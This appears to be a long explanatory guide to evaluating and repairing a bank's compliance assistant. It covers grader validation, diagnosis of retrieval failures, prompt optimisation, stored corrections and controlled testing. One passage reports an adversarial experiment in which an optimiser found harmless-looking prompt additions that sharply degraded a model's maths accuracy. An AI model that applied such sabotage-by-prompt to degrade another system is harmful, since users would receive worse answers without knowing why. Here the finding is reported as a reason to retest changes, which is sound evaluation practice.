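Showing a grader some answers that experts have already marked can bring its marks closer to theirs. XpertBench, the ByteDance benchmark, does this to reduce graders' bias towards their own answers.

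Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that giving software graders four examples improved nearly all of those they tested. On a task about emotional support for young people, however, four examples lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 0.65 to 0.55. Asking graders to reason step by step made results worse in 45% of cases.

Written guidance may add to the benefit. *Artificial Authority*, a review of automated graders in health care, describes a study in which developers refined a grader's instructions using 94 sets of medical questions and answers. On a scale from 0 to 3, the grader's average error fell from 1.20 to 0.94 with expert-marked examples, and to 0.62 with scoring guidelines. The grader may do worse on new questions if the developers measured its error on the same 94 sets.

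For C2, the bank could include three examples: a clear pass, a clear failure, and the answer Maria and Tom disagreed on, with the lawyer's reason for failing it. It must then leave those answers out of the test. The Rwandan graders had four examples and still missed demographic bias, so each criterion still needs to be tested even when graders have examples.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

Agreement statistics don't say how much agreement is enough. Calderon and colleagues designed a test that gives a yes or no by asking whether the grader represents the experts about as well as one of their own colleagues does. The bank could apply it to C2 as follows:

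1. At least three officers mark the same 50 to 100 answers, and so does the grader.
2. The bank leaves out one officer, say Maria. For each answer, it checks whether Maria or the grader agrees better with the remaining officers.
3. It calculates the share of answers on which the grader did at least as well as Maria, and the share on which Maria did at least as well as the grader. Ties count for both.
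4. It subtracts an allowance from Maria's share because her time costs more. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts. The grader beats Maria if its share is higher than her reduced share by a statistically significant margin.
5. The bank repeats this for each officer, with a correction for running several tests. The grader passes if it beats at least half of them.

If the grader did better on six of 100 answers, Maria did better on nine and they tied on 85, the grader's share would be 0.91 and Maria's would be 0.94, because ties count for both. The allowance of 0.2 lowers Maria's share to 0.74, so the grader easily beats her.

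Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten sets of human judgements. On nine of the sets, at least one model passed with some form of instructions. But results varied within a single task. On photographs of skin lesions, the models passed on colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. The bank should therefore run the test separately for each criterion.

With the usual allowance, the test can be far too easy to pass when failures are rare. Suppose five of 100 answers fail C2 and all three officers catch every one. A grader that marked every answer "met" would do as well as each officer on 95 answers, giving it a share of 0.95. Each officer's share would be 0.80 after the allowance, so the grader would pass without catching a single failure. If half the answers failed C2, the same grader would fail. Without the allowance, this grader would fail in both cases, but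 so would one that only matched the officers, because the test requires a clear lead.

Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version for such unbalanced marks and suggest a stricter pass mark where the stakes are high. For a critical criterion, the bank should use a sample with many failures and limit how many of them the grader may miss.

The original test works best when the same people mark every answer. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts it for reviewers who grade different answers. It repeatedly draws a small group of human marks for each answer, replaces one with the software's, and checks whether agreement within the group gets meaningfully worse. About 100 answers were often enough, and models passed in about half the cases. This version would suit a bank where six officers share the grading.

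### Dividing the work

Software is best suited to grading alone when a criterion asks for one specific fact. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), automated graders did narrow jobs such as extracting a diagnosis or finding its position in a list. When a clinician checked their work, at least 95% of what the graders identified was correct, and they had found at least 96% of what they should have. Criteria that depend on local knowledge or professional judgement need an expert.

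For the SAR question, the bank could divide the marking like this:

| Criterion | Who marks it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| C3: cites the regulation | Software alone | A text search can find the citation. |
| C5: record the detection date | Automated grader alone | The fact is specific, and a wrong mark costs only three points. |
| C4: telephone call in urgent cases | Automated grader; an officer if the question suggests an emergency | The call becomes critical in an emergency. |
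| C1, C2 and N1: deadlines and confidentiality | Automated grader first, then an officer for every answer in a release test | A missed failure could lead an officer to break the law. |

The grader can also mark the critical criteria on its own while maintainers compare early versions of a change, because no one relies on those answers yet. Before a release, a "not met" from the grader can alert the officers to a problem, but a "met" shouldn't be enough to clear an answer. The officers should still mark these criteria before they see the grader's result.

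Even where the grader works alone, officers should mark a random sample each month, along with some answers that contain known errors. The bank should repeat the full check when:

- the supplier updates the model behind the grader
- someone changes the grader's instructions or examples
- an expert rewrites a criterion, or the rule behind it changes
- the assistant moves to a different model or starts writing in a different style
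- users begin asking questions in another language or on a new subject
- the monthly sample turns up a critical failure that the grader passed

In the last case, officers should also regrade earlier answers on that criterion, since the grader may have passed others with the same mistake.

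## Tracing a failed criterion to its cause

Two critical failures blocked the bank's release. Suppose one was the answer that gave a bank with no suspect 30 days from detection and "a further 60 days" to identify one. The "not met" mark on C2 shows that the deadline is wrong, but not what to repair. Once the bank has confirmed that the mark is right, someone has to find where the wrong deadline came from.

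### Five causes of the same error

*AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) sorts failed answers by the part of the system that needs repair. The assistant, also called AskALCF, helps people use the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre. All five causes the paper lists could also occur at the bank.

| Cause | How it could produce the wrong deadline | Who repairs it |
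|---|---|---|
| Corpus | The regulation is missing, or the corpus has only an outdated summary of it. | The team that maintains the documents |
| Retrieval | The corpus contains the rule, but the search didn't deliver it. | The search engineers |
| System prompt | The instructions tell the assistant always to give a date, so it guesses. | The team that writes the instructions |
| Model | The model received the 60-day limit and added it to the first 30 days. | The team that chooses and runs the model |
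| Tool | A date calculator failed, and the model counted the days itself. | The team that runs the software |

Guessing why an answer failed a criterion can waste effort on the wrong fix. If the search missed the regulation, a new model would probably make the same mistake, and adding a second copy of the regulation to the corpus might not help either.

### Two tests that leave out the answer

The first test is whether the passages the model received were enough to answer the question. It comes from *Sufficient Context* (2024), a study by Google researchers, in which a checker sees only the question and the passages and labels the passages sufficient or insufficient. AskALCF adds a second test, which is whether the necessary information was anywhere in the corpus.

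| Were the passages enough? | Was the information in the corpus? | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Corpus |
| No | Yes | Retrieval |
| Yes | Yes | The answer itself, and so usually the model |

Whoever runs these tests should not have seen the assistant's answer. A checker who has read "a further 60 days" might accept a stray mention of 60 days as sufficient, and one who knows the answer is wrong might assume the passages were bad. The officer who failed the answer has already read it, so the bank should give the tests to a colleague or to software.

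The first test must use the original question and the exact passages the model received. The second test checks what the corpus contains, so it can use reworded questions and several kinds of search. AskALCF breaks a complex question into the facts an answer needs and decides which are essential before checking whether the corpus has them. Otherwise, the checker could label a missing fact unimportant because it was missing. For the SAR question, the ordinary deadline and the 60-day limit are essential, but the telephone call is not.

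Both tests can give the wrong result when documents are outdated. Suppose the bank's corpus contains the regulation but not FinCEN's notice of November 2026, which postponed some filing deadlines. A checker who doesn't know about the notice would consider the regulation sufficient and blame the model for the error, even though the model quoted the regulation correctly. The checker therefore needs to know which source and version a correct answer depends on.

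The second test is harder in a very large corpus. *Re:CAP* (Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026) works with live collections of about 70 million and 123 million passages at JPMorgan Chase. Its software lists the topics that an answer and its passages cover, writes questions about topics that seem to be missing, and searches again. On public test collections, human annotators checked 123 documents that the software had found and three standard searches had missed, and judged that 78.9% added relevant information to the original answer.

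This method costs about $1.70 a question on the live collections, so it suits occasional audits. Because it uses the answer to decide what to look for, it is better at finding gaps than at identifying what caused a failure. It also can't detect that a document is missing from the corpus. C2 is easier for the compliance bank, because the rubric was written from a known regulation that a maintainer can look up directly.

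### Why answer quality comes last

AskALCF applies 28 rules in a fixed order and stops at the first one that fits. In outline, the order is:

1. **Tools.** Did a tool or service fail?
2. **System prompt.** Did the answer break an explicit policy, for example by discussing the wrong computer or failing to ask for an essential detail?
3. **Corpus and retrieval.** What do the two sufficiency tests show?
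4. **Model.** If the passages were enough, did the answer contradict them, cite something that doesn't exist, or reach a wrong conclusion?

If the search doesn't retrieve the 60-day limit, the model will probably give an incorrect or incomplete answer. Software that checked correctness first would attribute that error to the model instead of the search. A low correctness score also can't show whether the system prompt gave a bad instruction or the model failed to follow a good one.

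The software records "no failure" only when it has positive evidence that the passages were sufficient and the answer was right. If no cause has enough support, it records "unknown" and leaves the case to a person.

Other diagnostic systems use a similar order. *RECTIFY* (Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald, 2026) checks retrieval before checking whether an answer is faithful to the retrieved passages, because faithfulness is hard to interpret when the passages are poor. *RAGExplorer* (2026) also checks retrieval before it checks for most faults in the model's answer.

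In *Legal RAG Bench*, Butler and Butler (2026) check for hallucinations first. They count any answer the passages don't support as a hallucination, whether or not the search found the right passage, because a lawyer can't verify an unsupported answer. That is a good reason to reject the answer, but their results show that the hallucination label is a poor guide to what needs fixing. On 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, GPT-5.2 gave 18 unsupported answers with one search model and only three with another. Nothing else in the system had changed, so retrieval caused most of the 18. Butler and Butler's company makes the better search model, which is a reason for caution about the size of its lead.

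### How well AskALCF's diagnosis works

Jiang and colleagues ran their software on 2,174 answers from 1,229 real conversations. They then used experts' corrections to revise its rules and prompts, and reran it on the same answers. The number of answers with no diagnosis fell from 900 (41.4%) to 309 (14.2%). Of the rest, the revised software assigned a cause to 1,295 and found no failure in 570.

Most of the improvement came from getting the first sufficiency test to work. In the earlier run, the test gave no result for 729 answers, and 684 of those had no diagnosis at the end. After the revision, only 106 of the 684 still had none.

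A diagnosis can still be wrong, so the researchers compared a sample of diagnoses with experts' judgements. Three scientists labelled the causes of failure in 150 answers, and a fourth settled disagreements.

| Answers | Agreement before revision | Agreement after revision |
|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 108 (72%) | 123 (82%) |
| The 52 held-out answers | 35 (67%) | 40 (77%) |

The held-out answers are the better guide because the researchers did not use them to propose or choose revisions, but the gain is only five answers. If the revisions had made no real difference, five changed diagnoses would all improve or all worsen about 6% of the time. About two thirds of the 150 answers also had a label from only one expert, and some causes were too rare to assess separately.

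Even after the revisions, the software disagreed with the experts on almost a quarter of the held-out answers. That level of agreement may be good enough for sorting a long list of complaints, but a person should confirm the cause of a critical failure before anyone tries to fix it.

The diagnosis can also vary between runs because a language model writes extra search queries for the second sufficiency test. Two otherwise identical runs produced different queries for all 78 questions tested, which changed the final diagnosis for 16% of answers. Jiang and colleagues now save and reuse the queries.

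All the labelled answers come from one supercomputing centre, where people ask how to log in or submit a job. Nobody has tested the system in medicine, law, finance or compliance. The two tests should make sense in those fields, but judging whether passages are sufficient may be harder when the answer depends on an exception or an effective date. The researchers also tried two repairs offline and compared them with null runs, but had not yet added a corrected document to the live corpus.

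### Is retrieval usually to blame?

When the passages AskALCF retrieved lacked a fact that the answer needed, the corpus contained that fact 76% of the time, so most of these gaps were retrieval failures. An early version of the software wrongly identified the corpus as the cause for ten of 97 answers. At a bank, that mistake would lead someone to write or buy documents the bank already has.

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) also found retrieval to be a serious weakness. Eighteen experts traced 1,924 essential facts for 200 questions from the retrieved passages to the citations and the final answers. For 31% of the questions, none of the top 16 passages was relevant. Together, the passages covered only 40.7% of the essential facts.

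The study linked omissions and factual errors to different faults. When the search found no support for an essential fact, the small model Llama-3.1-8B included it 39.4% of the time, compared with 46.7% when the same model answered without retrieval. Factual errors were more common in statements that cited irrelevant passages. For example, GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study that had used that dose but hadn't examined its safety. These are associations in older models, but they suggest checking first whether the search found support for a missing fact, or whether the cited passage supports an incorrect one.

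*MAM-AI* (2026) is a counterexample. It describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs on a phone, so it has to use a small model. A better search model raised the share of useful passages from 27.0% to 39.6%, but the share of key facts in the answers rose only from 12.5% to 12.6%. That share was higher, at 17.8%, without any retrieval. The main limit was the model, and more work on the search would have done little for the midwives. An organisation can't assume that the most common cause of failure in someone else's system is also the most common in its own.

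### What reviewers should write down

A reviewer who marks C2 "not met" and moves on leaves the maintainers very little to work with. Four short entries are enough to start a diagnosis:

| Entry | For the SAR answer |
|---|---|
| Failed criterion | C2, critical |
| Wrong passage in the answer | "a further 60 days to identify one" |
| Source the answer needed | 31 CFR 1020.320, text of 7 August 2026 |
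| Reason | "The answer adds 60 days to the first 30. The rule allows 60 days in total, so the officer could file 30 days late." |

A reviewer's reason for failing a criterion should describe the error and its possible harm. "Bad retrieval" is less useful because it is a guess about the cause, and the reviewer may not have seen the retrieved passages. AskALCF's reviewers also explain their corrections in writing. According to Jiang and colleagues, the corrected label identifies the error, and the explanation suggests which rule, instruction or source of evidence to change.

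*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar record for hospitals, based on the meetings in which surgeons review complications without blaming individuals. Clinicians record what they asked the AI, what it replied, what a safe reply would have been, the possible harm and a supporting source. They don't have to investigate the software, and technical staff add the model version and logs later. Each review ends with a corrective action, a person responsible for it and a date.

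There is little evidence for this particular form. Two of the researchers used it to classify five illustrative cases and agreed on all 20 classifications. This shows that the categories are usable, but not that they prevent errors. Still, the division of labour seems right for a bank, since a compliance officer can explain the rule better than a search engineer can, and shouldn't have to read server logs.

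Software should save the rest automatically: the question, the passages in the order the model received them, the system prompt, the tool calls, and the versions of the model and corpus. Without these records, a maintainer may ask the same question a week later, get a correct answer and never learn what went wrong.

### Grouping and ranking the failures

*Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) offers practical advice, rather than experimental results, on turning such notes into a list of problems. An expert reads the records of at least 30 answers and writes a free-form note on the first failure in each, because an early error can cause later ones. The expert then groups similar notes, names each group and counts the failures in it. After the first 30, an AI agent can suggest more examples for the expert to accept or reject. The review continues until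 new records stop revealing new types of failure. Husain and Shankar suggest a pool of about 100 varied records.

Groups of failures should be narrow enough to suggest a repair. "Retrieval failure" is too broad because it covers several different faults. Murugaraj and colleagues use 23 types. If irrelevant passages crowd out useful ones, the system needs to rank them better, while a question with two parts may simply need more passages. In a small test with 100 synthetic questions, their software sorted five to 16 failures into two or three groups, depending on the search method.

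Many failures can come from far fewer faults. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) grouped failed questions by how retrieval behaved. On questions about hospital records, 41 faults accounted for 228 answers that were poorly supported by their retrieved passages.

Repeated questions can distort the counts. AskALCF's 1,229 conversations began with 927 distinct questions, one of which users asked 33 times. If the bank counted each repeat separately, one badly handled question could look like 33 problems. It should count each distinct question once and record the number of repeats beside it.

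Suppose the bank's reviewers find these groups:

| Failure type | Distinct questions | Times asked | Critical? | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rule arrives without its exception or limit | 7 | 12 | Yes | Retrieval |
| A recent notice is missing | 2 | 31 | Yes | Corpus |
| The answer has no citation | 24 | 40 | No | System prompt |

The bank should rank the problems by severity and then by the number of distinct questions affected, which puts the incomplete rules first. Ranking by frequency alone would put missing citations first. The bank needn't follow the order rigidly. Adding the missing notice, for example, might take ten minutes and help with two questions that officers have asked a total of 31 times, so there is little reason to delay it.

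### The missing half of the deadline rule

The SAR answer belongs to the first group. Before anyone can search a corpus, software divides its documents into passages, often of a fixed length. At the bank, one passage ended just after the sentence with the 30-day rule. The next passage began with the sentence that allows the extension when there is no suspect, then continued with the 60-day limit, the telephone call and several unrelated paragraphs.

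The search ranked the first passage highly because it was mostly about filing deadlines. It ranked the second too low to reach the model. The maintainers work this out as follows:

1. The logs show no tool failure.
2. The system prompt says to answer only from the passages and to cite them. Nothing in it explains the wrong deadline.
3. A second officer, who hasn't seen the answer, reads the question and the retrieved passages. She finds the 30-day rule but nothing about a bank with no suspect, so the passages were not enough.
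4. A maintainer looks up the regulation in the corpus and finds the extension and the limit in the next passage. The information was there.
5. The maintainer records retrieval as the main cause and "rule separated from its exception or limit" as the failure type.

This is a known risk with legal texts. *PIKE-RAG* (2025) warns that splitting laws and regulations into fixed-length pieces tends to lose key conditions. *CTRAG* (2026), a study of automated compliance checking, notes that small passages work well for single clauses but can break up a requirement that spans several. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*. The sentence describing a company's new booking platform fell just outside the retrieved passage, and the assistant replied that the documents did not specify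 the platform.

That assistant's answer stated that something was missing. The bank's assistant instead supplied "a further 60 days", although none of its passages mentioned 60 days. It probably reproduced the rule half-correctly from its training data. The maintainer records this as a second fault because the model broke the instruction to use only the passages. The missing passage also explains why the answer left out the telephone call and failed C4.

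A model can leave out a condition even when the passage it receives is complete. *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (2026) describes cases in which retrieval worked but the model omitted a caveat or one part of the answer. To check for this, the maintainer gives the bank's model the whole paragraph by hand and asks the question several times. If the model consistently answers 60 days from initial detection, the missing text explains the failure. If it still sometimes answers 90, it is also misapplying the rule, and rejoining the two sentences won't be enough.

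## Changing prompts and retrieval and testing the change

If the bank's model answers "60 days from initial detection" every time the maintainer gives it the whole paragraph of the regulation, the maintainer should fix retrieval. Adding "remember the 60-day limit" to the system prompt would be quicker, but it would help with only one question and leave other rules in the corpus cut in half.

### Repairing the system prompt

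Changing the prompt makes sense when the assistant had the information but lacked a clear instruction. The bank's missing citations are an example, because the system prompt requires the assistant to cite its passages but doesn't specify how or where.

| Repair | Example | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Specific instruction | "After each deadline, name the section that sets it." | Clutter in simple answers |
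| Graded example | The answer "normally 30 days, longer in some cases", with the lawyer's reason for failing it | The assistant copies the example's style or length |
| Rule for asking | "If the deadline depends on whether there is a suspect and the officer hasn't said, ask." | Needless questions |
| Rule for escalating | "Refer disputes about the date of detection to the officer responsible for SARs." | Too many referrals |

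In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had clinicians label the errors after each revision of a prompt for turning transcripts of mock consultations into clinical notes. Each of the 18 experiments covered 25 transcripts. Two doctors from a pool of 50 checked every sentence of each note against the transcript and looked for relevant statements it had left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements. Errors counted as major if they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

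Across all the experiments, 1.47% of the 12,999 sentences in the notes contained hallucinations, and the notes wrongly omitted 3.45% of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts. Hallucinations were rarer but more often major (44%, compared with 17% of omissions).

The table compares three of the experiments.

| Errors in 25 notes | Experiment 3: general warnings | Experiment 8: detailed style rules | Experiment 5: extract facts first |
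|---|---|---|---|
| Major hallucinations | 4 | 1 | 25 |
| Major omissions | 24 | 10 | 47 |
| Minor omissions | 114 | 74 | 188 |

The prompt in Experiment 3 included a warning that every decision was "life or death". In Experiment 8, the researchers replaced that warning with detailed rules, such as recording important negative findings and listing each drug with its dose and frequency. In Experiment 5, they had the model list the facts in the transcript before writing the note. This step made every kind of error more common, and the researchers abandoned it.

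Specific rules may well work better than dire warnings, but this comparison can't prove it. The researchers aimed to change one thing at a time, but Experiment 8 also used a different note template. The fall in major hallucinations could easily be due to chance. If five errors were randomly divided between two equally good prompts, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 1 would occur 37.5% of the time. The fall in major omissions is harder to attribute to chance.

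In another series of experiments, Asgari and colleagues revised a prompt for writing notes in a fixed data format. Over four versions, major omissions fell from 61 to none, while hallucinations fell only from four to three. The results are encouraging, but each experiment guided the next prompt, so the final prompts were tailored to consultations the researchers had already seen. The model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and the researchers worked for the company whose product they were improving.

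Sometimes changing the prompt doesn't reduce the risk enough. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a system in Taiwanese hospitals that occasionally reported an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. The developers tightened the prompt and had nurses check every note, but still considered the risk unacceptable. They stopped using the model for vital signs and displayed the recorded values directly. Similarly, the bank could use ordinary software to calculate filing dates once an officer enters the date of detection.

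### Optimisers that use written criticism

Software can also rewrite the prompt, by trying many versions and keeping those that score well. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, give such software written criticism along with the scores. A score of 0.73 doesn't suggest a repair, but "the answer adds 60 days to the first 30" does. At the bank, GEPA would work like this:

1. The bank divides its working questions into a feedback set and a selection set. The assistant answers the selection set with the current prompt, and a grader scores each answer.
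2. The software chooses a prompt to improve. At first there is only one. Later it chooses at random among prompts that have the best score on at least one selection question, favouring those that lead on more questions.
3. The assistant answers a small batch of feedback questions with that prompt. The software collects the passages, answers, scores and reasons for any failed criteria.
4. A language model reads all this, works out which instructions may have caused the failures, and rewrites the prompt.
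5. The assistant answers the same batch with the new prompt. If the score has not improved, the software discards the new prompt.
6. If the score has improved, the assistant answers the whole selection set with the new prompt, which joins the pool.
7. The software repeats steps 2 to 6 until it has used its budget. It returns the prompt with the highest average on the selection set.

Step 2 keeps the software from using its whole budget on one promising idea. In four tests with a small model, always revising the current best prompt raised the average score by 6.05 points, while GEPA's method raised it by 12.44.

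GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0 to 65.2 across six tasks, including mathematics, fact-checking and following instructions. The best rival optimiser reached 59.1. None of the tasks involved professional advice. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that human graders' explanations could also be used as criticism, which would suit a bank whose officers already write down why an answer failed.

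Much of the gain may come from simply trying many prompts. In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) had a model write prompts from randomly chosen examples, without criticism, and kept the one that scored best on separate questions. With GPT-4.1 Mini, this matched GEPA's average score using 55% fewer runs. GEPA still did better on some tasks that required multi-step reasoning, and the comparison used only one run of each method. Even so, the bank could reasonably try the simpler method first.

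Either method needs an automated grader. GEPA used an average of 3,936 runs per task, and grading that many answers would cost about $36,000 at the $9.17 per answer that Williams and colleagues paid clinicians. The optimised prompt may produce answers that score well because the automated grader misses their faults, so officers have to grade the final version themselves.

An optimiser may also write rules that fit only the failures it has seen. *TextResNet* (2026) tries to prevent this by telling the rewriting model to look for patterns across a whole batch and write rules that will hold for future inputs.

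Harmless-looking additions to a prompt can have large effects. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to find a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini worse at mathematics without contradicting its instructions. The resulting prompt added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mainly because the model began ending its responses with the placeholder text instead of an answer. Additions that aren't designed to do harm are unlikely to do as much damage, but it is still worth retesting behaviour that a new instruction isn't meant to change.

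### Repairing the corpus and the search

For retrieval, the diagnosis usually points to a particular repair.

| Finding | Repair | Side effect to check |
|---|---|---|
| The corpus lacks a document | Add it | It displaces better passages on other questions |
| An old version competes with the current one | Retire the old version, or filter by effective date | Questions about past filings lose the rule that applied then |
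| The search returns a rule for another place or type of business | Filter by jurisdiction and institution | Wrongly labelled documents disappear |
| A rule and its exception are in separate passages | Use larger or overlapping passages | Fewer different passages fit in the text the model receives |
| Officers and documents use different words | Rewrite the query | Added words send the search off course |
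| The right passage ranks slightly too low | Rerank the results | Answers take longer |
| The search keeps confusing similar passages | Train it on passages that experts marked right and wrong | It gets worse on topics without expert marks |

*Test-time Corpus Feedback* (Rathee et al., 2025) surveys several of these methods. One rewrites the query by adding words from the top results of a first search, which works badly if those results are irrelevant. Another uses a language model to generate related terms, some of which may be plausible but wrong. For example, a model that gets the SAR rule wrong might add "90 days" to the officer's question.

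Reranking uses a slower but more accurate model to reorder the results of the first search. Rathee and colleagues point out that it cannot recover a document the first search missed. If the bank reranks the first 50 passages and the one with the 60-day limit is ranked 70th, reranking will not move it up. Even if that passage is among the 50, it might stay near the bottom because most of its text is about other things.

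To train the search model, experts need to mark the passages as well as the answers. The passage with the 30-day rule was correct and relevant, although the SAR answer failed. A model trained to avoid every passage retrieved for a failed answer would stop returning that passage.

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRAG*, try to identify more carefully which facts mislead an assistant. Their assistant retrieves chains of linked facts from a database called a knowledge graph. After each answer, a language model rates from −1 to 1 how much each chain helped or misled the assistant. The software uses those ratings to adjust a score for each fact, and facts whose scores stay low become less likely to appear in later searches. This improved accuracy by 7.34% over the best existing systems of this type. Most of the feedback came from a language model that could see the correct answers, so at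 the bank, officers would have to supply that knowledge.

### Storing past corrections

Saving each correction and retrieving it when someone asks a similar question is quicker than retraining a search model. Pelc, Kamhi and colleagues (2025) built such a system, FLARE, at the chip maker Intel and describe it in *Enhancing LLMs through human feedback*.

When a user corrects an answer, a language model rewrites the exchange as a clear question, a factual statement and any general advice on style. If a later question is similar enough, FLARE adds the factual statement to the retrieved passages and the advice to the model's instructions.

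The researchers loaded FLARE with 210 comments that users of an internal assistant had written over a year, and tested it on 80 reworded versions of the original questions. FLARE found a relevant correction for 76 of the 80 (95%), but the model used the correction in only 61% of its answers. In one case, a user had explained that a manufacturer used only two of three product models. The assistant received that correction but still listed all three.

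Pelc and colleagues think important details may get lost when software simply adds corrections to the rest of the text. FLARE also gives every correction the same weight, regardless of who wrote it or when. That would be risky at a bank. An October 2026 correction about filing dates could contradict FinCEN's November postponement, and a correction about the postponement would be wrong for reports due after 29 December. Each stored correction should have a named expert, a source and an expiry or review date.

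Bang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, propose two measures of whether a correction works:

- **Correction lag** is the time between receiving a correction and consistently giving answers that reflect it.
- **Post-feedback performance** is the accuracy on questions that call for the same correction but use different words.

If an officer corrects the SAR answer on Monday but the assistant keeps giving the wrong time limit until a monthly update, the lag is several weeks. If the assistant then answers the original question correctly but fails on "We don't know who did it, so what's our last filing date?", the correction has not carried over to a differently worded question.

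Their own system, PatchRAG, stores the question, the corrected answer and the evidence. It ranks stored corrections with this formula:

*relevance = λ × similarity to the old question + (1 − λ) × similarity to the evidence*

The researchers set λ to 0.5, giving both parts equal weight. The first part matters because a new question may look much more like an old question than like a paragraph of regulation. On three sets of general-knowledge questions, PatchRAG's average score rose from 52.6 to 62.3 after it received corrections. A system retrained with the same corrections rose from 52.5 to 57.3 and took longer.

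The researchers also tested PatchRAG with bad corrections. On one set of questions, it scored 36.2 before the corrections and 49.8 after good ones. When half the corrections were wrong, it still scored 44.1. When the corrections were long explanations that mentioned the right answer only vaguely, it scored 34.7, slightly worse than with no corrections. For the bank, "the limit is 60 days from initial detection" is therefore a much more useful correction than a paragraph about the purpose of the rule.

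These figures are probably optimistic. GPT-4 played the expert and wrote the corrections by paraphrasing the test questions, so every test question had a closely matching correction. The two measures also don't show whether a correction changes answers it shouldn't. The bank should include questions such as "How long do we have if we know the suspect?", where the answer must stay at 30 days.

### How to test a change

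The testing of AskALCF, the assistant at Argonne National Laboratory, is a useful model for testing repairs. Jiang and colleagues compared the repaired system with the original results and with a null run, which repeats the unchanged system. They needed the null run because about a quarter of individual answers changed even without any change to the system.

Maintainers usually test a repair on questions that have just failed, and this makes almost any repair look good. Suppose the assistant has an even chance of failing each of 20 questions, and ten fail. If the maintainers ask those ten again without changing anything, about five will pass. If they had repaired the assistant first and compared the results only with the first run, they would wrongly credit the repair with those five passes.

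The bank can use the following procedure:

1. **Change one thing.** If the maintainers edit the prompt and the passages together, they can't tell which edit helped. The model, corpus, rubric and grader must otherwise stay the same.
2. **Name the targets and controls in advance.** Targets are questions that should improve, and controls are questions that should not change.
3. **Use a held-out set.** The people making the change should not see its questions or use them to choose between versions.
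4. **Run the unchanged system again.** This null run should be as recent as the run with the change.
5. **Compare the changed system with the null run.** Count the answers that improved and those that got worse, because the two can cancel out in an average.
6. **Measure the opposite error.** A rule that reduces needless questions may also stop the assistant from asking necessary ones.

Many answers can change while the overall rate barely moves, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In one of AskALCF's null runs, the overall rate moved by only 0.016, although 27 of 188 answers had changed. The bank can't solve this by removing unstable questions, because different answers can change on each run. When Jiang and colleagues made a meaningless edit to their diagnostic software and ran it twice, nine of 171 diagnoses changed the first time and 11 the second, but only two changed both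 times.

The researchers used targets and controls when revising that diagnostic software. They accepted three changes and rejected nine, which suggests that many sensible ideas fail when tested fairly.

The researchers tested two repairs to the assistant itself, one to its prompt and one to its documents. The prompt repair was meant to stop the assistant from asking users to clarify questions it could already answer. They ran 288 questions through two models and kept the retrieved passages fixed.

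| Answers, out of 288 | First run | Null run | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 asked for clarification | 145 | 128 | 101 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 answered when it should have asked | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 asked for clarification | 69 | 68 | 37 |
| GPT-5.6 answered when it should have asked | 15 | 17 | 24 |

The new prompt appears to save Claude Opus 4.8 from asking 27 questions. This is a fairer figure than the 44 found by comparing with the first run, because 17 of those questions also disappeared in the null run. Compared with the null run, one model had five more cases where it failed to ask a question, and the other had seven more.

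That may be a good trade-off for someone trying to log in to a supercomputer. In compliance, one missing question about whether there is a suspect could do more harm than 20 needless questions, so the bank should set the acceptable ratio before seeing the results. The controls changed too, so the effect may have come partly from editing the prompt, regardless of what the edit said. Jiang and colleagues say that checking this would require a placebo prompt, with an edit of similar size but no relevant instruction.

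The test of the document repair did include a control similar to a placebo. The corpus contained nothing about five AI coding tools that users asked about, so the researchers drafted a page on them, and the person responsible for that content approved it. When the researchers gave the page directly to the assistant, the share of expected facts in its answers rose from 0.070 to 0.202. With an unrelated page of the same length, the share was 0.060, so the improvement came from the new information rather than the extra text.

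The researchers also added the page to an offline copy of the corpus. On the four target questions, Claude Opus 4.8's completeness rose to 0.299, compared with 0.127 in the null run, and GPT-5.6's rose to 0.173, compared with 0.089. Scores on the 64 controls changed little. Four questions is a small sample, and even the better result left out most of what a complete answer needed. Jiang and colleagues have also designed a retrieval repair of the kind the bank needs, but have not yet run it.

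### Leaks and overfitting

A change can pass the test without improving the assistant. If a maintainer adds the SAR question and its correct answer to the system prompt, the assistant will meet C2 and still misread other rules with exceptions. The same happens if the rubric ends up in the corpus, because the assistant can then retrieve the answer key. Stored corrections can easily leak answers in this way, since reviewers write them about questions that failed a test.

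Chen found that the training and test data in an earlier optimiser's benchmark shared some material, and removed the overlap before comparing methods. Dividing questions at random can still put rewordings of the same question in different sets, so the bank should keep all versions of a question, and all turns of a conversation, in the same set.

A held-out set also becomes less reliable the more often maintainers use it to test changes. If they try 20 useless changes on it, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. They should choose between versions on the working questions and use the held-out set only to test the version they have chosen.

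The bank can overfit to the rubric even if no question leaks. For example, an instruction to mention the telephone call and the detection date in every answer would earn points on C4 and C5 but would clutter answers to unrelated questions. To check for this, officers can compare old and new answers without seeing the rubric or knowing which is which. A second expert can write criteria for a few questions after the change is finished.

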